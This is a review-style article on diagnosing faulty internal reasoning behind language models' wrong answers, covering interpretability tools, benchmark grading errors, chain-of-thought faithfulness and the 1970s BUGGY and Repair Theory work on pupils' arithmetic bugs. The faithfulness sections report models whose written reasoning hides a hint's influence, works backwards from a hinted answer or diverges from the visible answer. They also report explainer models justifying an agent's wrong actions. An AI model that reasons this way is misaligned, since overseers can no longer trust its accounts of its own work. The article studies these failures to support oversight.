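# Diagnosing faulty internal reasoning in language models when their answers are wrong

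## What diagnosing a wrong answer involves

Diagnosing a language model's error means finding out which computation inside the model produced a particular wrong answer. The work belongs mostly to interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Education researchers did something similar earlier, when they tried to work out from a pupil's wrong sums what the pupil was doing. Diagnosis is useful to people who oversee AI systems because a test score measures how often a model fails but gives very little information about why, or where it will fail next.

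Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta released in 2024, gets a simple comparison wrong. When the prompt has the form "Q: ... A:" and the question is which of 9.8 and 9.11 is bigger, the model answers 9.11. When the prompt drops those labels and ends in "Answer:", the model answers 9.8. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, ran each version a thousand times and got the error every time with the first format and never with the second. (The runs used temperature zero, a setting at which the model always takes its top-scoring continuation, so a thousand runs amount to little more than one.)

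Dealing with this error involves four tasks. Detecting it means establishing that the answer is wrong, which is easy here because 9.8 is 9.80. Locating it means finding the step that failed, either in the model's written text or in its internal computation. Explaining it means identifying the computation that produced 9.11 rather than 9.8 or a refusal. Repairing it means changing something so that the model answers correctly, ideally without spoiling answers that were already right. Success at one task often doesn't make the next one possible, and people sometimes manage a later task after failing at an earlier one.

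### Finding the step that failed

Good evidence on the gap between detecting an error and locating it comes from agents, language models that work through a task in many steps and often pass work to one another. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models transcripts of agent runs that had ended in a wrong answer and asked for the earliest step that caused the failure. The models therefore didn't have to detect that something had gone wrong. The five commercial models tested, among them Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, identified the right step in 43 to 52% of short transcripts (nine steps on average) and in 25 to 39% of long ones (29 steps on average). All the percentages for the long transcripts are multiples of 1/28, so there were probably only 28 of them. The differences between models therefore mean little,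 but the drop from short to long transcripts is easier to believe.

Diagnosis is difficult partly because an early mistake causes errors in later steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that these later steps can look worse than the original mistake, and a method that scores each step separately will then identify one of them as the source. Models show a similar bias toward later steps when they inspect their own reasoning. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) finds that they locate their errors better when the reasoning is divided into discrete steps, but they still pick later steps than stronger reference models do.

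A model looking for an error can also find the right place and misjudge what is there. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without. On one dataset, the evidence that models cited from the faulty note overlapped with the erroneous sentence 69% of the time, compared with 13% for a random choice. But the models often called both notes faulty, and in 38% of those failures, on average, the model had picked out the relevant sentence in both.

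Finding where an error occurred also doesn't explain why it occurred. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) scores the location and type of failure separately on failed agent runs, with GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 as judges, both now well behind the best models. With a plain prompt, the judges found the failing step in 2–4% of cases and the type of failure in 18–21%. A more structured method raised these figures to 28–31% and 42–46%. Even identifying the type correctly doesn't explain what in the model caused the failure.

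### Written reasoning and internal computation

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought, and readily explain a mistake when asked. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) collected 603 such explanations from six models that had tried to match texts to their authors' ages. After each session, the researchers revealed the correct answers and asked the model to explain its reasoning. Only four explanations blamed the texts or the setup. DeepSeek V4 opened 108 of its 114 by thanking the user, which no other model did. The researchers conclude that these explanations are better read as plausible text than as a readout of the process behind the answer. That seems right as a default, but proving an explanation false requires comparing it with the model's computation, which counting phrases does not do.

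A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 of them. In each layer, a set of attention heads carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that is already there. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write it (with some technical detail left out), the vector x at layer l becomes

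x(l+1) = x(l) + attention(x(l)) + feedforward(x(l) + attention(x(l)))

The vector at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing it with the hidden state at the final position. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Because every component adds to the same running vector, researchers can ask how much each one contributed to a given token's score.

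On this view, an answer is wrong because the wrong tokens got high scores. The written text need not show what caused those scores. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of unwritten reasoning. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", it first activates an internal representation of Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this representation with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". They add that written reasoning often misrepresents internal reasoning. Latent reasoning models feed their hidden states back into themselves instead of writing out their steps, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested whether people can still interpret those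 steps.

### Tools for looking inside a model

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some property from a model's hidden states, such as whether a given step of a transcript is the one that failed. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Zheng and colleagues trained probes on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The probes identified the failing step in 48% of short transcripts, where the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. They take this as a sign that the hidden states contain information that the model's answers don't reflect. But the probes learned from labelled examples that the model never saw, which may explain part of the gap.

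Vocabulary projection decodes an intermediate hidden state as if it were the final one, producing a ranking of possible output tokens. It requires no training, but it relies on intermediate states encoding information in the same way as final ones, which is only roughly true.

Ablation means replacing the output of chosen parts of the network with zeros, an average or values from another prompt, and observing how the answer changes. It gives stronger evidence than a probe because it intervenes on the network, although the replacement values can cause disturbances themselves. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. They usually test a circuit by ablating everything else and checking whether the behaviour survives, so the result can depend on how they measure the behaviour and which replacement values they use.

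Single neurons are awkward to use for diagnosis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A transcoder is trained to stand in for a network layer. Only a few of its units, called features, are active at a time, and they are easier to interpret than neurons. An attribution graph shows how the active features influenced one another and the final output on a single prompt. Because the stand-in copies the model imperfectly, the graph is a hypothesis about the model, and Lindsey and colleagues check theirs by suppressing features in the original network. They report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

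### From explanation to repair

An error can become visible far from the place where it can be fixed, as the 9.11 error shows. Using vocabulary projection, Sandoval found that the two prompt formats diverge at layer 25, where the token "9" becomes the most likely in the working format but stays at 0.3% in the failing one. This measure is imperfect because both 9.8 and 9.11 begin with "9", so the split could reflect how soon the model starts on a number rather than which number it chooses. Copying whole hidden states from the working format into the failing one around layer 25 produced gibberish. Copying only the output of the attention heads fixed the error, but only at layer 10. Copying in the reverse direction, from the failing format into the working one, caused the error.

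The transplant result is decent causal evidence that something in layer 10 matters for this question, but it is much weaker as an explanation. Sandoval tried five pairs of decimals, and the failing format produced an error on two of them, 9.8 against 9.11 and 10.9 against 10.11. The transplant fixed the first error but never the second. The paper is also inconsistent about the mechanism, stating in one place that the repair needs all 32 heads of the layer and in another that any eight even-numbered heads are enough. Rewording the prompt is the easiest repair, but it doesn't help explain the cause.

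Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, studied the opposite situation, where the relevant information seemed easy to find but the repair mostly failed. In their medical triage task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model flagged 65 of 144 dangerous cases. Given one dangerous and one harmless case at random, a probe on the model's hidden states would rank the dangerous one higher 98% of the time. Yet the best attempt to correct the model by shifting its internal states recovered only 19 of the 79 missed cases, and lost 4 of the 65 the model had caught.

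The 98% probably overstates the model's ability somewhat. A single physician wrote 132 of the 144 dangerous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, so a probe could achieve much of that score by recognising who wrote the text. The study's other main result does not depend on the probe. In a second model, which routes its computation through named medical concepts, suppressing the concepts relevant to the danger corrected 17 of 85 misses and undid 25 of 47 correct detections. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 misses and undid 29 correct detections, so the concepts' names were evidently no guide to what had gone wrong.

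People can also get an error repaired without having solved the earlier tasks. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Tyen and colleagues that models can correct a faulty step once someone points it out, though they cannot reliably find it themselves. Those models are now old, but the result fits the agent transcripts, where newer models still miss the faulty step more than half the time in long runs.

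### Bugs and slips

Explaining an error requires identifying what kind it is. Education researchers defined a bug as a faulty version of a correct procedure, specified precisely enough that running it on new problems predicts the exact wrong answers. A slip is an error that no stable procedure explains, such as miscopying a digit once. Someone who knows the bug can predict which future questions will be answered wrongly, but with slips they can at most estimate how many.

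An obvious bug that could explain the 9.11 error is reading the digits after the decimal point as a whole number, so that 11 counts as more than 8. This rule predicts that the model will also judge 8.12 larger than 8.7, 7.85 larger than 7.9 and 3.25 larger than 3.4. Sandoval tested all three pairs in the failing format and the model got them right, so it does not follow that rule, at least not consistently. Calling the error a slip is no more accurate, because it recurs whenever the same prompt is repeated. The model may follow a narrower rule, or it may have two competing procedures, with the numbers affecting which one it uses. Five pairs are far too few to tell. Repetition on one question is not enough to show that an error is a bug. The proposed procedure must also predict the model's answers to other questions, including those it answers correctly.

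### Why wrong answers matter most to an overseer

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that benchmarks can show when a model fails, but that explaining and fixing the failure requires claims about the model's internals that an experiment could refute. They acknowledge that many current claims fall short of this standard, since the same intervention often works on one input and does nothing on a similar one.

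Another mistake is to assume that explaining how a model succeeds also explains how it fails. Correct answers are weak evidence of the procedure behind them because many procedures can produce them. In all five of Sandoval's pairs, the larger number has fewer digits after the decimal point, so a solver that always picked the shorter number would get full marks. An explanation can likewise produce correct answers without capturing the model's procedure. Suppose someone isolates a small circuit that answers 9.8 where the full model answers 9.11. The circuit gets the comparison right but can't explain the model's error, because whatever pushed the model towards 9.11 is in the part the circuit leaves out.

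Recent work, including Dilgren and Wiegreffe's and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), finds that explanations often account well for a model's correct answers but miss many of its errors. An overseer who relies on such an explanation therefore understands the model's correct answers better than its errors, which need more attention.

Researchers who studied student errors faced the same task decades earlier. They could not record what happened in a pupil's head or switch parts of it off, as researchers can with a model, so they had to infer the faulty procedure from the answers on a worksheet. They wrote candidate procedures as computer programs and compared the output with the pupil's mistakes digit by digit. One such program from the 1970s, BUGGY, imitated pupils with faulty subtraction procedures. Researchers can make the same comparison with a model's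 answers, and they can also give the model as many extra questions as they want.

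## Confirming the error and reading the written reasoning

Before comparing a model's wrong answers with candidate procedures, an overseer has to check that the answers are wrong. This is easy when the question is comparing 9.8 with 9.11, and much harder for the problems that strong models still fail. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had set the problems, the physicists found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and in each such case the agent's answer matched the corrected one. Two prompts had also left a convention open, so the researchers changed the grading key to accept more than one answer.

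### Wrong keys and wrong graders

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review apparent errors on six physics benchmarks. They counted a case as a model error only if the question was well posed, the reference answer was correct and the model's answer was wrong. It was a grader error if the scoring program rejected a correct answer, and a benchmark error if the question or reference answer was faulty. In one grader error, the problem was to find the tension in a rope that holds three balls of weight P together while a fourth rests on top. The model answered P/(3√6) and the reference answer was √6P/18. These are equal, but the scoring program compared how the expressions were written and gave no credit.

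On the three benchmarks that draw on public sources, only 4 of the 152 cases the physicists reviewed were model errors. This proportion doesn't apply to all apparent errors, because the review covered only questions where the original scoring had failed every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. Selecting these questions favors ones with wrong answer keys, since even a model that always finds the right answer will be marked wrong on every attempt if the key is wrong. The model still makes real errors. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions written by experts, it scored 47% before the review and 79% on the questions that remained after it.

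Agreement between models on the same "wrong" answer is another sign of a bad key. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports an audit of multiple-choice medical questions with Claude Opus 5.5 as the auditor. The auditor chose its own answer to each question before rating the key, and a second reviewer, told to defend the key, re-examined every objection. On 94 questions that no model had solved, at least eight of the twelve models gave the same "wrong" answer, and the objection to the key survived review on 59 of these. But the auditor is also a language model and may share the others' mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) finds that odd-looking failures on everyday reasoning questions recur across different models, even on individual items, so agreement is a reason to recheck the key but doesn't settle the right answer.

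Mathematics benchmarks also contain errors. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a collection of very hard problems, lists corrections to 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and to 12 in Tier 4, plus 12 removals. Anyone who doesn't first check the benchmark for errors may look for a bug in a computation that was correct.

### Repeating and rewording the question

The next step is to check whether the error repeats. Rerunning the prompt at temperature zero adds almost no information, so more useful tests are sampling at the settings people normally use, rewording the question, or writing new questions with the same structure.

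In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how rewording questions affected 13 models, the strongest from the now old GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 families. They had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase questions from two factual and two mathematical datasets, filtered out paraphrases that changed the meaning, and ran the models without random sampling. Average accuracy usually moved by less than five points, but up to 23% of individual questions went from right to wrong or the reverse, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets got conflicting answers. A little of this is probably due to paraphrases that still changed the meaning, since human annotators confirmed that the wordings were equivalent for 92–98% of the pairs they checked. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports similar instability on multiple-choice questions. On average, models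 gave the same answer to a question and all five of its paraphrases for about 70–85% of questions.

For the factual questions, Faghih and colleagues recorded only whether an answer was correct, incorrect or missing, so a model that names three different wrong people counts as consistent. That is fine for measuring reliability, but finding a bug requires recording the exact wrong answers.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates a model's error into bias, which is systematic, and variance, which changes from sample to sample. On two sets of exam-style questions, both increased on questions that made models reason for longer, and variance made up a growing share of the total. Reasoning length affected that share more than model size did. Long reasoning should therefore produce more errors that no single procedure explains. But high variance doesn't prove that an error is a slip, because a model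 that alternates between two stable bugs, as pupils can, would also have high variance.

### Narrowing down the stage

If the error repeats, the overseer can look for where it enters the computation. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) proposes a "multi-tape" description of a running model, named after the tapes of a Turing machine. It separates seven stores of information: the raw input, the token history, the rules for turning text into tokens and back, the model's parameters, its intermediate activations, the token scores with the selected token, and the text that the user sees. A chain of thought belongs to the token history.

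An intervention changes one store and lets the rest of the process continue. Boman calls the system sensitive to the intervention if the error rate changes, which means that the following difference is not zero:

Δ = error rate without the intervention − error rate with it

The table gives one comparison for each of the four stages where an error could enter.

| Stage | Comparison | What a changed error rate indicates |
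|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | Supply two different token sequences that spell the same text | The model is sensitive to how the text is divided |
| Learned computation | Replace one chosen activation, at a named layer and position | That activation affects the error |
| Choice of output token | Keep the scores fixed and change the rule for picking a token | The selection rule contributes to the error |
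| Feedback from earlier text | Insert correct, slightly corrupted or irrelevant reasoning before the answer | Later computation uses the written steps |

Boman points out that tokens still contain the information needed to count a word's letters, although people often blame tokenisation for miscounts because the model receives chunks of text instead of single letters. If a tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", the model could store the number of r's in each token, one and two, and add them. A better score with another split would show that the split matters, but not that the original one made the letters unavailable to the model. Boman also cites a 2024 study by Fu and colleagues in which word and token frequency had little effect on letter counting, while string length, token count and repeated letters had more. These results fit trouble with counting at least as well as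 trouble with unfamiliar tokens.

Two of these comparisons apply to the 9.11 error. In Sandoval's runs, the model always picked the top-scoring token, so random sampling didn't cause the error. The transplant at layer 10 tested the learned computation.

A positive Δ doesn't identify the root cause, because changing an early stage alters everything after it. Δ is also an average, so it can be near zero or negative when an intervention repairs some answers and spoils others. Suppressing medical concepts in Basu and colleagues' second triage model had this mixed effect. Boman's scheme is a well-organised list of tests, but Boman reports no experiments.

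For the feedback stage, Boman suggests comparing the model's direct answer with its answers after being given each of four texts: its own reasoning, a correct version, a version with one small corruption, and irrelevant text of the same length. The irrelevant text controls for any benefit from extra tokens regardless of their content. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) shows how this comparison can mislead. The researchers gave models correct reasoning steps but changed the last sentence to state a wrong answer. In the main test of 500 trials, the model followed the wrong answer 63% of the time and gave the correct one 28%. A tester who inserts reasoning that ends in an answer may therefore measure little more than copying, so it would be better to cut the passage off before the answer.

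### Uncertainty in the written reasoning

Many models can return the probability of each token along with the text, which makes the written reasoning an easy source of evidence. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) used these probabilities to distinguish committed failure, in which the model settles early on a wrong path, from persistent uncertainty, in which it never settles on a path. They tested nine models from five families, ranging from Qwen3.5-2B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on school mathematics, competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming.

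For each response, they computed measures of uncertainty, such as the gap between the two most probable tokens, over the whole text and over opening portions of 128 to 2,048 tokens. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from these measures whether the final answer was wrong. They called a combination of model and dataset committed if the classifier did better with an opening portion than with the whole text, and persistent otherwise. Of the 23 combinations they kept (some of them difficulty levels within one dataset), 14 were committed and 9 were persistent.

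Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 cases, but that count overstates the evidence because 14 of the cases were defined as committed by showing the predicted advantage for an opening portion. The pooled difference was also small, at 0.013 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.020) on PR-AUC, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a classifier picks out failures. Choosing the best of several opening portions probably inflated this difference.

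The labels also describe a model's failures across a whole dataset, so an overseer can't use them to determine whether a particular answer came from an early commitment. Early uncertainty might predict failure simply because hard questions are recognisably hard from the start.

Thoria and colleagues took 15 samples per question from three models on the science questions and found that agreement between samples predicted failure far better than token uncertainty for all three (about 0.78 against 0.42). This held even for the model they had classed as committed, although a model that has committed to a wrong path would be expected to repeat the same wrong answer across samples, making agreement misleading. Combining the two signals raised the score by 0.026 to 0.045, with confidence intervals that included zero.

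### Steps that change the outcome

Token probabilities show where a model was uncertain, but not which sentences affected its answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured that effect directly and then tested whether a reader can recover it from the text. They define the importance of a step as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. Take the text before the step, s, and let the model complete it many times. The share of completions that reach the model's original final answer estimates the value V(s). Then add the step the model actually wrote, a, and repeat the process to estimate Q(s, a). The advantage is the difference:

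A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In one correct response to a geometry problem, the model raised the possibility of a mistake in two similar sentences. The sentence about the problem setup had no effect on the probability of the final answer, but the one about the coordinates of point A led the model to find a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to 94%.

The researchers called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. They tested small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 180 mathematics problems and sampled 50 completions at each step. Consequential steps were rare, making up around 2% of all steps for the smallest model with its extended thinking mode off. The researchers then had other language models try to find these steps from the text alone. Without special training, even the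 best of them scored only one-ninth to one-sixth of the maximum that sampling noise allows.

Du and colleagues also trained models, which they call critics, for the task. The critics' PR-AUC was roughly half the ceiling on responses with wrong answers, but only 10–20% of it on responses with right answers. The contrast is sharper among the 0.5% of steps that the critics ranked highest. On held-out problems from the training datasets, 55–60% of those steps were consequential in wrong responses, close to the ceiling, but only 8–16% in right ones. Even in wrong responses, precision fell to about half the ceiling when the critics selected 2% of steps.

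This reverses the usual pattern, in which explanations account for correct answers better than for errors, but the task is different. People usually test an explanation of a model by checking whether it reproduces the model's exact answer, even when that answer is wrong. The critic sees the whole response, including the final answer, and only has to identify where the outcome changed. It has also been trained on many labelled examples of such places.

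Consequential steps are often easier to guess in wrong responses. In those responses, the step that states the final answer was most often consequential, which suggests that the model often arrives at a wrong answer at the very end. A critic could score fairly well by flagging such statements, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the result. They also suggest that obvious mistakes may be easier to spot than the steps that lead to a solution. In correct responses, the consequential steps were more often expressions of doubt or self-checks, which look much like the many doubts and checks that change nothing.

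Du and colleagues note that a step can be logically necessary and still have zero advantage if the model would have reached the same answer from any point. Likewise, if a model makes the same subtraction mistake every time, writing the mistake down barely changes the probability of the wrong answer. Advantage should therefore be better at finding slips than stable bugs.

Stable bugs may have been uncommon in these data. Without thinking mode, only 1–3% of wrong responses had a more than 50% chance of ending in their wrong answer at every step, starting with the first. The figure was 12% for the one model tested with thinking mode. An overseer would often prefer to know which step reduced the chance of a correct answer, but the judges and critics were even worse at finding that step.

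### When the text leaves out the cause

A step can influence the answer without giving the real reason for it. Researchers call written reasoning faithful when it reflects the process that produced the answer. They usually test this by adding a misleading hint to the prompt, seeing whether the answer follows it, and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result that reasoning models disclosed their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that wrote detailed arguments for wrong answers after biased prompts had led them to those answers. In one of its examples, researchers looked inside the model and found that it had worked backwards from a hinted answer of 4, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that led to 4. Models also sometimes write down a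 mistake and correct it internally without mentioning the correction.

Many newer models produce a long reasoning text and then a separate answer for the user, and the two can diverge. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 such models and 10,506 cases in which the model gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested. The reasoning text and the visible answer diverged in 55% of these cases, and the rate varied widely by model, from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash. Some models would have given the same wrong answer without the hint, so not every case shows the hint's influence. Still, someone who reads only the visible explanation can miss a lot.

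Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, looked for the path that such an influence takes inside the model. They asked two models to judge moral dilemmas and added a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. Accuracy fell from 76% to 73% for a small Gemma 4 model and from 72% to 63% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A keyword-assisted search found explicit acknowledgement of the suggestion in at least 4 and 113 of 500 responses. (The suggestion left most answers unchanged, so the remaining responses are not all cases of concealment.)

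The researchers then trained a small module to edit hidden states so that the model behaved as if the suggestion were absent, or present when it wasn't. They used the module to identify important positions, then tested those positions by swapping activations in the original model. A substantial part of the suggestion's influence passed through the words of the question and through filler tokens such as spaces, line breaks and punctuation, where a reader of the text would have no reason to look.

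Du and colleagues found a related effect on the same collection of dilemmas. Adding a cue towards one verdict reduced the share of a small Qwen model's responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%, because the answer was usually settled before the reasoning began.

Planted hints let researchers know the cause of an error in advance, but they can't show how often written reasoning misrepresents an ordinary error. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, come closer to measuring this. They use a language model to map which earlier steps logically support each later one, and measure how much the tested model's predictions depend on steps outside that support. The more they do, the less faithful the reasoning. Across five open models and three datasets, the final answer was less faithful when the model was less certain of it, with rank correlations between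 0.33 and 0.80.

The reasoning behind wrong answers, however, was not consistently less faithful than the reasoning behind right ones. For the largest model, it was slightly more faithful on two mathematics datasets and less faithful on questions that require combining several facts. The measure covers only how much an answer depends on the written steps, so it can't detect reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Still, the results don't support trusting written reasoning whenever the answer is right and doubting it only when the answer is wrong.

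Two other approaches compare the written reasoning with something outside it. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) collected 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The written steps stayed very similar and only the closing attribution changed, though GPT-4o was a clear exception. At least one answer in each pair must be wrong, and steps that fit both answers can't show which one is. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares the text with the model's hidden states as the reasoning develops. Their trends were more similar when the reasoning was faithful, particularly near the end, so the comparison might eventually help to flag unfaithful text.

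Some systems use a separate language model to explain what an automated agent did, and that model can justify the agent's mistakes. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, tested this with a simulated agent that adjusts electricity generation to German demand. They counted an action as wrong if it changed generation in the opposite direction to the next change in demand and the agent's own planner rated an action in the other direction as better. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified the wrong action in 16 of 20 cases, and a Gemini model did so in 19 of 20. The models cited correct figures but presented the wrong action as cautious or as following the forecast.

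With 20 cases per model, the 95% intervals run from 58% to 92% for GPT-4o and Claude and from 76% to 99% for Gemini, so the test can't rank the three models. The prompt presented the action as deliberate and asked why the agent chose it, which invites a justification. Raval and colleagues didn't test a neutral prompt, kept no clear record of how they selected the cases, and formalised their definition of a wrong action only after the experiment. All the cases come from about eight days of data in one domain, and the explainers are old models. The result is best taken as a warning about how the request is worded. Raval and colleagues suggest asking whether the action was justified instead of why the agent took it, but they haven't tested this.

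Written reasoning can still supply hypotheses. If a model states a rule, an overseer can test it on new questions without first deciding whether the model followed it. Sandoval tested the whole-number rule this way, using other pairs of decimals.

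## Listing the faulty procedures that could produce the errors

When the written reasoning states no rule, or the stated rule fails, an overseer needs other candidate procedures to test. Tutoring researchers began writing pupils' faulty procedures as programs in the 1970s, and they also developed systematic ways to find those procedures.

### Two wrong sums

*Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a pupil who answers 328 + 917 with 1345 and 989 + 52 with 1141. The correct totals are 1245 and 1041.

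The pupil carries but never resets the carry. In 328 + 917, the units add up to 15, so the pupil writes 5 and carries 1. The tens give 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, which produces no new carry, but the pupil still adds the old 1 to the hundreds and gets 3 + 9 + 1 = 13. In 989 + 52, the units give 11 and a carry of 1. The tens give 8 + 5 + 1 = 14, and the pupil adds the new carry to the old one to make 2. The hundreds then give 9 + 2 = 11. Brown and colleagues suggest that a child who counts carries on their fingers could easily make this error by forgetting to fold them back down.

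Both answers are exactly 100 too large, so a cruder rule, "add an extra 100", fits them just as well. A sum with another column can distinguish the two rules. In 2457 + 1268, the units give 15 and the tens give 5 + 6 + 1 = 12, which raises the pupil's carry to 2. The hundreds then give 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 and the thousands 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. A pupil with this bug should therefore answer 5825, while the cruder rule gives 3825 and correct addition gives 3725. The bug also explains why the pupil got 216 + 13 right, since nothing carries. The pupil should also get every sum of two two-digit numbers right, because there is no later column for the carry to affect.

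Another pupil's teacher believed for much of a school year that his errors were random. When a column added up to 10 or more, he usually wrote down the carry and dropped the units digit. Given a word problem that required 2975 + 1828, he set up the sum correctly but answered 3191. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. He made the same mistake in multiplication, writing only the 4 from 8 × 6 = 48. A description of his addition alone would have missed that connection, so Brown and colleagues wanted a representation in which different skills could share parts.

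### Procedural networks and BUGGY

Their solution was the procedural network, which breaks a skill into subprocedures and records which call which. Subtraction, for example, includes lining up the numbers, working through the columns, borrowing and looking up single-digit differences. Each subprocedure has a correct version and can have several faulty ones, two or three on average in their subtraction network. Running the network with a faulty version produces the answers a pupil with that bug would give. To diagnose a pupil, the program runs the faulty versions, singly and in combination, on the problems the pupil has done and keeps those that reproduce the pupil's answers.

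Running the procedure matters because people are poor at predicting a bug's effects. Brown and colleagues observed that people tend to consider only the steps that the current problem uses and miss other uses of the same subprocedure. For 15300 − 9522, which is 5778, the bugs in their network gave more than twenty different wrong answers. One was 14222, which a pupil gets by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in every column.

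The researchers built the network into BUGGY, a game in which the computer plays a pupil with a hidden bug and teachers set it problems until they can imitate it. One team started from the answer 17 + 5 = 13. The pupil was adding up all the digits, 1 + 7 + 5, but the team decided that it was adding the carry to the units digit, since 7 + 5 is 12 and 1 + 2 is 3. Their own test problems seemed to confirm this, and they realised their mistake only after trying larger numbers and getting 51 + 1707 = 21. A list of rival bugs guards against this kind of mistake by making the diagnostician consider explanations that wouldn't otherwise come to mind.

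Playing the game BUGGY seemed to help trainee teachers explain systematic errors. In an experiment, 24 of them explained 55 errors correctly before playing for about ninety minutes and 75 afterwards. The experiment had no comparison group, so some of the gain may come from having taken a similar test before.

In 1978 Brown and Burton reported using the method on 20,000 test items from 1,300 students. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) reports a catalogue of 89 observed bugs in subtraction. By then the researchers had analysed several thousand tests, many of them with DEBUGGY, a program that automated the diagnosis, and were finding few new bugs. They counted a procedure as a bug only if it generated all of a pupil's answers on a test, so chance matches were unlikely. *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning* (VanLehn, 1987) gives a count of 76 for subtraction and cites similar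 studies that found 68 bugs in adding fractions and 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers.

### Deriving bugs from a correct procedure

A catalogue of observed bugs leaves out any that nobody has seen yet. VanLehn also stresses that a bug is only a notation for a systematic error and doesn't explain it. Repair Theory was an attempt to derive the bugs from a few general principles, which would also produce candidate bugs for skills that nobody had studied.

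Brown and VanLehn begin with correct subtraction, written as a dozen rules. Three of them deal with a single column:

- If the bottom digit is blank, copy the top digit into the answer.
- If the top digit is smaller than the bottom one, borrow.
- Otherwise, write the difference.

The next step is to delete a rule, to represent something the pupil has forgotten or never learned. Suppose the borrowing rule is missing and the problem is 425 − 283. The units give 5 − 3 = 2. In the tens column the pupil would normally borrow, but now only the ordinary rule applies, and it calls for 2 − 8. The pupil knows that a larger digit can't be taken from a smaller one and gets stuck, which Brown and VanLehn call an impasse.

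A pupil who reaches an impasse in a test tends to improvise, whereas a computer program would stop. Brown and VanLehn describe the improvisations as a small set of repair heuristics, which include skipping the step, giving up, swapping the two digits, backing up to an earlier choice, using a step from addition, and falling back on counting (if you have two apples and someone takes eight, you have none left). Any repair can follow any impasse, so one missing rule yields several bugs.

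| Repair | Tens column of 425 − 283 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the step | Left blank | 2 and 2, with a gap |
| Give up | The pupil stops | 2 |
| Swap the digits | 8 − 2 = 6 | 262 |
| Fall back on counting | 0 | 202 |

Swapping the digits gives the bug that produced 14222 above, which is listed in the catalogue as Smaller-From-Larger. Its derivation needs only one deletion and one repair. Some bugs need more repairs because a repair can lead to a second impasse, but Brown and VanLehn knew of none needing more than three. A few deletions cause no impasse. For example, a pupil who changes a zero to 9 when borrowing, but doesn't then borrow from the next column, gets 179 instead of 79 for 207 − 128 without noticing anything wrong.

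The last component is a set of critics, which reject repairs whose results would look wrong to the pupil. One critic forbids a gap in the middle of an answer, and another forbids reducing the same digit twice. Violating a critic can also cause a new impasse. For example, a pupil who has to write 10 in a single column may notice the problem and improvise again.

### Generating the real bugs and no absurd ones

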